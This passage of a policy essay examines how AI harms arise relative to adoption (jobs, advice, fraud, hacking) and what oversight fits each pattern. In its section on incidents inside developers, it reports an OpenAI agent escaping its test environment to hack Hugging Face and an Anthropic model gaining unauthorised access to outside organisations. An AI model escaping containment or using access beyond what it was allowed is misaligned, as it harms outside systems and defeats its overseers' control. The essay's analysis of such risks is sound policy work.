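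Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, and little comes from dismissals, as one would expect if firms replace staff with AI only as they leave. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. However, that classification is based on Anthropic's records of conversations in which users delegate tasks, which are an imperfect sign of substitution.

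Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their results, reports that the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

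If AI is responsible for even part of the gap, this harm came sooner than the exposure formula implies, since Americans use AI for only about 5% of their working hours. An employer can stop advertising a job before AI can do it. Firms have expected AI to cut jobs faster than it did, and being turned away because of a mistaken forecast harms a young applicant as much as being replaced by AI.

Hiring of young people has also fallen in France. *Generative AI*, a 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compared hiring across occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Among people aged 21 to 29, permanent hires fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The gap corresponds to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the most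 exposed occupations.

Young people also left those jobs less often, with exits falling by 23% in the most AI-exposed occupations and by 6% in the least. If firms used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100, they would now hire 72 and lose 77. They would shrink by only five people a year, but newcomers would find 28% fewer openings. This may be why total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. It also makes the cause harder to identify, because anything that makes people stay in their jobs, such as a weak economy, will cut hiring too.

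The employment gap for young workers in AI-exposed occupations is smaller in Sweden than in the United States. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* describes a study of registers that cover the whole Swedish workforce up to June 2025. Within the same employer, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fell by 6.5% compared with other occupations, so the fall cannot be explained by AI-exposed jobs being concentrated in struggling firms. The researchers attribute the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to the economy.

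Canadian data are the best reason to doubt that AI explains most of the pattern. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not a job was AI-exposed. Growth was weaker for people under 30, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, but Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the effect of AI from the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes and the trade dispute with the United States. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a later Statistics Canada study also found little sign that AI was to blame. Head Topics' article on that study (November 2026) adds that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little AI exposure.

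The timing and the ages also fit badly with AI as the cause. CSLS's *Weak Hiring, Not Layoffs, Behind Canada’s Youth Unemployment Surge* (2026), from an Ottawa research centre, found that unemployment had passed 20% among 15- to 19-year-olds, who mostly work in places like shops and restaurants, where AI can do little of the job. Weaker job finding explained 89.3% of the rise in Canadian unemployment since early 2023. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in AI-exposed occupations had more trouble finding work than others, while their rates of leaving or losing jobs stayed similar. But it measured that rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

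### Lost skills and wrong decisions

Lost skills can show up within months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the study doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. If they did, the harm fell on patients examined without AI, and a count of AI-assisted examinations would not show it.

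Wrong decisions also came early, even in closely supervised work. In June 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The opposing airline's lawyers looked for the cases and could not find them. Lawyers already did legal research, and their opponents had every reason to check it, so the mistake hurt the lawyers more than the court.

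When voters ask a chatbot where or when to vote, no opponent checks the answer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, just before the American midterm elections, 14% of their answers about the practicalities of voting were wrong or out of date. The error rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

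If one American adult in ten asked one such question, an error rate of 14% would produce more than three million wrong answers. Most would probably do no harm, since many people also hear about their polling place from a letter, a neighbor or the election office. AI is a substitute here for an official website that is usually right, so nearly all of the 14% is added error. The errors matter only in the weeks before an election, and yearly averages of exposure don't show that timing.

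Earlier tests found more errors. In 2024 a majority of testers rated about half of AI models' answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One model told Californians they could vote by text message, which no American state allows. A May 2026 study by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers to election questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The three tests asked different questions, so the lower figures are not proof that chatbots have improved. If error rates are falling, slow diffusion also reduces harm because most people start using chatbots after their makers have fixed the worst faults.

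### Companions and advice

When AI gives people something they didn't have before, the harms that depend on wide use are dependence on companions and bad advice to people who have nobody else to ask. Teenagers took up companions quickly. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. Those shares are far higher than home-computer browsing records for Character.AI would suggest, though some teenagers may have counted ordinary chatbots as companions.

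The effect of an AI companion on loneliness seems to depend on what it replaces. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. A companion may therefore help someone who would otherwise have spent the evening watching videos, while someone who would otherwise have called a friend gets about the same relief that evening and may see less of the friend in future.

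In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation at random, but people chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

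Even a low rate of harm can affect many people when a product is as widely used as ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people. The worst harms may appear before a product has that many users. In February 2024, about a year and a half after Character.AI opened to the public, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with its characters. His mother sued the company. A single death is not enough to establish how often AI companions contribute to others.

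Bad advice is harder to measure, because there is no record of what a person with no doctor would otherwise have done. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, came close to measuring it with an experiment on 1,298 people in Britain. They gave each person a description of a medical problem and asked what it might be and where to seek help. Some could ask a chatbot, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

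Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who asked the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without the models. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the important details out of a worried user. The result applies most directly to people who already have a search engine, and doesn't show whether chatbots help or harm people who would otherwise have guessed.

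### Fraud, fake images and attacks on software

Some harms need only a few people who know how to use AI. If 200 people in a country clone voices to defraud others, the losses depend on how many calls they make and how often victims believe them. Whether 6% or 60% of everyone else has a chatbot hardly matters, so average adoption is a poor measure of the danger.

Criminals also face few of the obstacles that slow down firms. They do not need a purchasing department's approval, they ignore rules on confidential data, and they can skip the checking that makes delegation unprofitable for many employers. Someone who sends 10,000 fraudulent messages learns which ones worked when victims reply, and loses almost nothing on the ones that fail.

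A single successful fraud can be very expensive. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of the firm's finance chief and several colleagues. Firms had barely begun to use AI at the time, but that did not prevent the fraud.

Sexual images made without consent follow a similar pattern among teenagers. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, found that about 2% admitted to making such images of someone else, while one in 17 said someone had made them of the respondent. That is about three victims for every person who admits to it, but the ratio is uncertain because 2% of the sample is only 24 people and others probably kept quiet. People skilled with editing software could make such images long before AI, so AI is a substitute for the tools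 they already had, but it gives a schoolchild with a phone a new capability.

For hackers, AI mostly replaces skilled labour. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80% to 90% of the work. Such a group could have attacked 30 organisations without AI by hiring more people, but AI lets it do so with fewer, and it can start as soon as a good enough model exists.

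AI is also finding software flaws far faster than before. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that by mid-November researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed close to 1.4%.

A steady share implies that the number of exploited flaws has at least doubled. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws means about 1,400 that attackers used, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. If attackers could handle only a fixed number of flaws, the share should have halved. The count may still overstate the harm, because attackers may have been using some of these flaws before anyone recorded them, in which case finding them helped the defenders. The count also doesn't measure how many computers were attacked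 through each flaw, and one flaw in a widely used program can do more damage than a hundred in obscure ones.

### Incidents inside developers

An AI developer's systems can cause harm even when nobody outside the company uses them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes two such cases from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

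With no outside users, U is zero and the exposure formula predicts no harm. Hours of use inside the developer are a better measure. If a developer with 1,000 researchers used agents at the rate OpenAI reached in October, 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, it would run about 45,600 agent-hours a day. If one escape happened in every ten million agent-hours, a rate chosen only for illustration, the developer would have one about every seven months. Doubling its use of agents would halve that interval, even if it never released a product.

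Harms of this kind can come before all the others, because developers test and use models before they sell them. Outsiders also find it hard to know how common these harms are, because an incident that a developer failed to notice or chose not to disclose would not appear in any count. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents themselves, as Reuters noted in December 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that European officials considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. Formal investigations could follow as early as December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

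### Where the harm falls

Harm from replacement tends to appear first in the offices of rich countries, where firms use AI most, and it falls unevenly there. About 4.5 million French employees hold the most AI-exposed jobs, and accounting, administrative and secretarial jobs rank highest. Women hold nearly 63% of these 4.5 million jobs but make up only 49.5% of all employees, according to *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that American women are more AI-exposed on average.

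Poor countries should see less of this harm at first. IEDP's *Generative AI and Jobs*, an older article on research by the International Labour Organization, judged large job losses there unlikely because poor infrastructure, low wages and the cost of the technology held back its use. Low wages slow adoption because replacing workers saves less money, which is also why fruit-picking machines spread only where pickers were expensive. But workers can lose their jobs to AI that nobody in their own country has adopted. If an American firm uses AI to answer customer calls it used to send to a contractor in Manila, the jobs are lost in the Philippines even though the adoption is recorded in American statistics.

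Bad advice and dependence arise mainly at home, and the places with the fewest doctors may have the most to gain and to lose. An answer about a child's fever matters more, whether right or wrong, where the nearest clinic is a day away. ChatGPT's weekly users have grown fastest in countries with lower levels of human development. Chatbots also tend to work best in languages with a lot of training text, so the rate of harm may be highest in places where medical help is hardest to get.

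Fraud and hacking can harm people anywhere, regardless of how widely AI is used around them. Incidents inside AI developers begin at a handful of companies, but an agent that escapes can reach any computer connected to the internet.

### Whether new capabilities do harm sooner

There are good reasons to expect new capabilities to do harm sooner than substitutes. Nobody knows what can go wrong, there is no older standard for them to meet, and people often use them without supervision. X-rays are a good example. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery at the end of 1895, and by the next spring experimenters were reporting burns and hair loss. Doctors had no earlier way to see inside a living body, so nobody knew from experience what dose was safe. Laboratories already owned the tubes that produced the rays, so X-rays avoided the slow start that is usual for a new technology.

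Substitutes can cause harm just as quickly as new capabilities. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a safer alternative to barbiturates, and patients only had to swap one pill for another. By the time its maker withdrew it in late 1961, it had caused severe malformations in thousands of children, and the worldwide total reached more than 10,000. Familiarity probably made the harm worse, since people had no reason to be suspicious of another sleeping pill.

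Google's AI Overviews are the closest parallel in AI. These summaries appear above ordinary search results, so people who already searched with Google had nothing to adopt, and the substitute spread as fast as Google turned it on. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study commissioned by The New York Times in early 2026, which found that the summaries often cited sources that did not support their claims, at rates between 37% and 56% depending on the model. A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, so these figures don't measure false answers, but they do show a fault in a substitute that reached a huge number of people at once.

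Harms that need many users seem to arrive faster when people can start with little change or expense, and when nobody checks the result. The made-up court decisions were caught because an opponent looked them up. Few people check a search summary, a companion's advice or a sleeping pill that way. Whether AI spreads as a substitute or as a new capability has little effect on when fraud, software attacks and incidents inside developers arrive.

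Comparisons of timing are also biased towards substitutes, because replacing something leaves records, so the first harms researchers measured may not have been the first to happen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could see a gap in youth employment in payroll data within three years of ChatGPT's release. Nobody keeps comparable records of lonely teenagers not calling a friend, or of people ignoring a symptom because a chatbot said it was harmless.

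## What kind of oversight each pattern needs

Most laws govern an activity, whoever or whatever carries it out. A bank that refuses a loan must obey the rules on lending whether a clerk or a program made the decision. So when AI takes over lending, hiring, medicine or driving, a regulator already oversees the work, a licence is often required, and the AI can be compared with the people or machines that did the job before. When AI does something new, there may be no regulator, no licence requirement and nothing to compare it with.

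### Jobs that already have a regulator

Thalidomide shows how much a licence can matter, even for a product that seems familiar. American law already required drug makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, while West Germany had no such approval system. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States.

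The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts, also count as high-risk, as do many medical devices that use AI. In most of the eight areas, AI makes or advises on decisions that officials, teachers or managers were already making.

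The duties attached to the list do not apply yet. The European Parliament's guide to the timetable, *AI Act* (updated October 2026), gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, which are 16 and 12 months later than the original dates. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Those bodies had published one standard by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only provided more time.

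Older laws still apply in the meantime. An employer who uses AI to help reject applicants must obey discrimination law. But these laws protect the people a job serves and do little for the people who used to do it. For example, a firm that stops hiring junior accountants breaks no accounting rule. Older laws also do little where a service had no regulator before AI. No agency checked the accuracy of search results before Google put AI summaries above them.

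### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Prescribing is one of the most tightly licensed jobs, and Utah is testing how to let an AI into it. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes an app from the company Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, at prices starting from $4.99 a month. It treats only adults, cannot prescribe pills, and chooses from a set of treatments that the state approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives three stages:

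1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a prescription pilot in which physician review is reduced in stages. At first, two physicians approve every prescription. Before reviews can become weekly, the AI's decisions must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and it must never miss a reason to refer the patient to a person. Reviews later become monthly and cover at least 10% of prescriptions. A severe reaction at any point returns the pilot to full review.

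Small stages can rule out only common errors. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars, after 100 patients without a dangerous prescription, physicians could be 95% confident only that the rate of such prescriptions is below 3%. After 500, they could be confident that it is below 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients. The uncertainty left by small stages is tolerable for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly mild and reversible, but it would not be for heart drugs. The office similarly demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

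Prescribing already had a regulator that could object to the use of AI. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board now has a working group that examines new proposals. The state now also requires 250 reviewed prescriptions in each group of medicines, instead of 250 in total, before Doctronic's AI can act alone.

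The state also addressed part of the worry that nobody is liable when an AI makes a mistake. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla bars the company from excluding liability for medical harm in its terms of use, and every prescription carries a licensed physician's name.

The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objects that staged pilots replace continuous human review with occasional review. That description is fair, but whether the change is a fault depends on how often the AI's performance changes, for instance when the developer replaces the model, because a monthly sample could take weeks to reveal a new error.

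### How American law tests for novelty

Sara Gerke, a law professor whom ASCO AI in Oncology interviewed, asks whether Nolla's app is also a medical device under federal law, which a state cannot waive. The answer would matter because the FDA sorts devices by whether something similar is already on sale. American device law is therefore a working test of the difference between a substitute and a new capability, and most devices that need the FDA's review go through the route for substitutes, called 510(k):

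1. The maker names a predicate, meaning a device that is already legally on sale. As *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains, the predicate settles the new device's category and the special controls it must meet.
2. The maker shows that the new device has the same intended use.
3. If the technology differs, the maker shows that the difference raises no new kind of safety question.
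4. The FDA clears the device if it is "substantially equivalent", which *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* defines as at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

A maker with no predicate can use the De Novo route if the device's risk is low or moderate. The FDA then weighs the device's benefits and risks directly and, if satisfied, creates a new category with its own rules. Later makers can name the first device as their predicate. De Novo thus gives a new capability the regulator and baseline it lacks, and later devices of the same kind enter as substitutes. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the strictest route.

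The regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL counted the FDA's 2025 decisions, and MedTech Dive (2026) reported average waiting times for the first half of 2026. *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, by the consultancy Innolitics, gives the FDA's target for De Novo.

| Route | Devices authorised in 2025 | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 3,238 | About 156 days on average |
| De Novo | 27 | Target of 150 days for 70% of requests |
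| Premarket approval | 41 | About 599 days on average |

The De Novo target counts only days when the FDA has the request, so the real wait is longer. The 510(k) figure also includes days when the FDA is waiting for the company. Measured the same way, the agency's 510(k) target had fallen to 112 days by 2025. Even so, 120 devices took the 510(k) route, the one for substitutes, for every one that took De Novo.

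The preference is as strong for AI. According to *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that reads heart scans, 97.1% of the 1,016 AI devices it counts came through 510(k), and high-quality clinical trials supported only 3.2%. The legal test for similarity is broad. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, makers of the AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024 named 141 different main predicates, 50 of which contained no AI.

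The test also compares a device only with other devices. *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms* lists two early AI products that went through De Novo in 2018. One detects eye damage from diabetes, and the other detects strokes on brain scans. Specialists already did both jobs, so for many patients the software was a substitute, but no earlier device had done either. An AI that replaces a professional can therefore legally count as new.

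The known weakness of 510(k) is that performance can decline over a chain of devices, each judged equivalent to the one before. Suppose a program misses 10% of tumours, and the FDA accepts a successor that misses up to two percentage points more, because a study of ordinary size cannot detect a smaller difference. If every maker names the latest program as its predicate and uses the whole margin, the fifth successor misses 20%, though no single step looks bad. In the 2024 sample, 137 of 141 predicates had themselves come through 510(k).

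For example, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL metal-on-metal hip implant without a clinical study, and DePuy withdrew it in 2010 after many of the implants failed early. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades. Some of those devices were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often.

AI devices could drift faster than hip implants because their generations are shorter. In the 2024 sample, predicates used by more than one device had a median age of 1.4 years, so five generations could pass in seven years, though that median comes from only 14 predicates. Regulators could prevent much of the drift by comparing each new device with the best current treatment, or at least with the first device in its category. In Utah, the physicians who review prescriptions serve as a fixed standard, which is a good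 reason for them to keep reviewing a sample indefinitely.

Device law also depends on the use the maker intends. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot usually needs no clearance, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

### Uses that nobody licensed

AI companions had no regulator. New York's law on them took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. Character.AI had opened to the public in September 2022, so the first state rules came a little over three years after mass use began, or eight years after if the count starts with Replika, an earlier companion app from 2017. Most American teenagers had already tried an AI companion before either law took effect.

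New York requires companies to remind users at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a person, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. California has similar rules, adds protections for minors, and lets injured users sue. A 2025 Utah law requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information.

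These laws mostly require notices and procedures, and none sets an acceptable rate of harm. Lawmakers had little basis for setting one, because nobody knows how much time with an AI companion is safe or what the user would otherwise have done. For an AI that prescribes drugs, by contrast, a regulator can ask whether it does so as well as a physician. California will begin to collect some evidence on companions in July 2027, when companies must start reporting how often they refer users to crisis services.

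Companion makers had little beyond general consumer law until their rules arrived after three years. The AI Act's high-risk rules will arrive five years after ChatGPT, but lenders and employers were under other laws throughout, so comparing the two delays is misleading.

Trading shows how quickly an established regulator can respond. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, partly because of automated trading. About five weeks later, American regulators approved new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share after a sudden fall.

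Schools acted quickly too. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, and lifted the block in May. Education Week reported that in September 2026 the city banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. Schools don't need a new law to do this because they already have authority over their pupils and networks. But they can't control the phones pupils have at home, where they do their homework.

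### Buying time before an ability spreads

Licences and companion laws do little against harms that need only a few users, because a fraudster or hacker will not apply for a licence. One response is to stop dangerous AI from spreading. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), argues that this cannot work for long, because matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year even as training the best model gets more expensive. An ability that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later, so controls on who has it would have to become ever more invasive.

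Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare. Governments could use it to help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. They could lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying the spread of an ability or by forecasting the ability sooner.

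The buffer may be short. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best ones, depending on the ability. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates a lag of about eight months.

They support buffers but think time alone achieves little. Their example of a buffer is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations, mostly large technology companies, early access to the model Mythos so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Hospitals, ports and water companies would need staff, money and tools adapted to their equipment as well as early access. Early access also holds back useful products and makes the developer's claims harder to check.

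*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt, which is that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. A year after a developer decides to withhold a model, 61% of those attackers would have an equivalent, but only 50% of defenders. Amateur attackers would have almost no access, so they are the people withholding actually stops. The substitution rates are assumptions, and each of the four release policies Commey compares, from tight control to open release, is best for some values of them.

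The same model shows how to use a buffer. Defenders gain a head start only if they finish deploying their defences before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. If attackers find substitutes at rate λ, defenders finish at rate μ, and public release comes after τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

If λ is Commey's 0.95, defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and the buffer is eight months, the chance is 58%. Doubling the buffer to 16 months raises it to 66%, while halving the time defenders need raises it to 78%. On these assumptions, speeding up defence helps more than lengthening the buffer by the same proportion.

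Toner accepts that buffers could fail if AI improves so fast that several threats arrive at once. She also doesn't apply the idea to the risk of people losing control of an AI system, because societies have long adapted to dangerous tools but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than people.

### Resilience and its critics

Resilience is the ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) earlier described a similar aim as reducing the harm from a given level of diffusion. In the exposure formula, that means raising s, the share of harm that safeguards prevent, without changing use.

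Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. A ban on dangerous models relies on a single barrier, so one cheaper training method could defeat it, while resilience spreads defences across society. The two point to programs that find software flaws automatically, which have outperformed human experts for years. The makers released these programs freely, and they became standard tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than an attacker does.

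Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view that AI will change jobs slowly but not their view of its dangers. Thompson argues that AI gains new abilities its developers didn't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary measures such as stopping a company from selling a product. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such measures tend to escalate, because governments would eventually have to restrict downloadable models and ordinary paid access too for the controls to last.

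They concede that attackers don't have to go through the slow organisational change that holds back firms, and that governments have invested little in resilience because it needs many agencies and legislators to cooperate. They don't fully resolve the problem that the first point creates for defenders, which are organisations. A hospital that takes years to adopt an AI that writes its letters may take as long to adopt one that protects its network, while a hacker can start using AI the same day.

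There is also little evidence that resilience works against AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts uneven and largely untested. The better evidence comes from older threats such as computer worms, though Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage there for a while.

### What adoption figures can tell a regulator

For harms that grow with the number of users, adoption figures show how much time legislators have left to act. Suppose a product's takeover time is four years, and legislators start work when 10% of its eventual users have it. If the law takes three years, as the companion laws roughly did, 75% will have the product when the law applies. If they had started at 1%, the figure would be 21%. With a takeover time of 20 years, starting at 10% would mean that only 18% had the product when the law applied, so legislators would have more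 time to wait for evidence.

The figures have to be broken down by use, though, because a count of chatbot users does not show how many ask about chest pain. Developers hold most of the records of what people ask, so regulators may have to require them to share those records.

Adoption figures give almost no information about hacking or about incidents inside a developer. Overseeing those risks requires testing models before release and inspecting the company. According to Lawfare, the American government briefly did something close to this in 2026. It banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model because it feared that they would help hackers, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June. In Europe, the Commission has had powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, but the Act exempts research and testing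 before a product reaches the market, so it is unsettled how far the Commission can investigate an escape from a test environment. Inspection is also getting harder because developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI.

The share of hospitals, utilities and other likely targets that have adopted defences is one adoption figure that does help with these harms. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging whether a downloadable model is too dangerous partly by how much harm the receiving society can absorb. On that view, the same model could be acceptable to release in one year but not another, or safe for one country but not its neighbour. To make that judgement, a regulator needs to know which likely targets have defences in place.

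| Pattern | What to monitor | Who can act | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over a regulated job, such as prescribing | Its errors compared with those of the people it replaces, even after review loosens | The existing regulator or licensing board | Before launch |
| AI replaces an unregulated tool, such as a search engine | Error rates in independent tests | The company, then consumer-protection agencies | Within weeks, if it reaches existing users automatically |
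| AI replaces workers | Hiring by age and occupation | Employers, and governments through training and benefits | When hiring falls, before dismissals begin |
| AI does something new for people at home | Users and hours for each purpose, and what people would otherwise have done | Legislatures, schools and the makers | Well before 10% adoption if use is growing fast |
| A few users can do serious damage | What the best models can do, and which likely targets have defences | Developers, security agencies and the targets themselves | Before release, then within a buffer of perhaps 3 to 12 months |
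| A developer's own agents cause harm | Hours of internal use, escapes and near misses | The developer, and any regulator with power to inspect it | During testing, before anyone else has the model |
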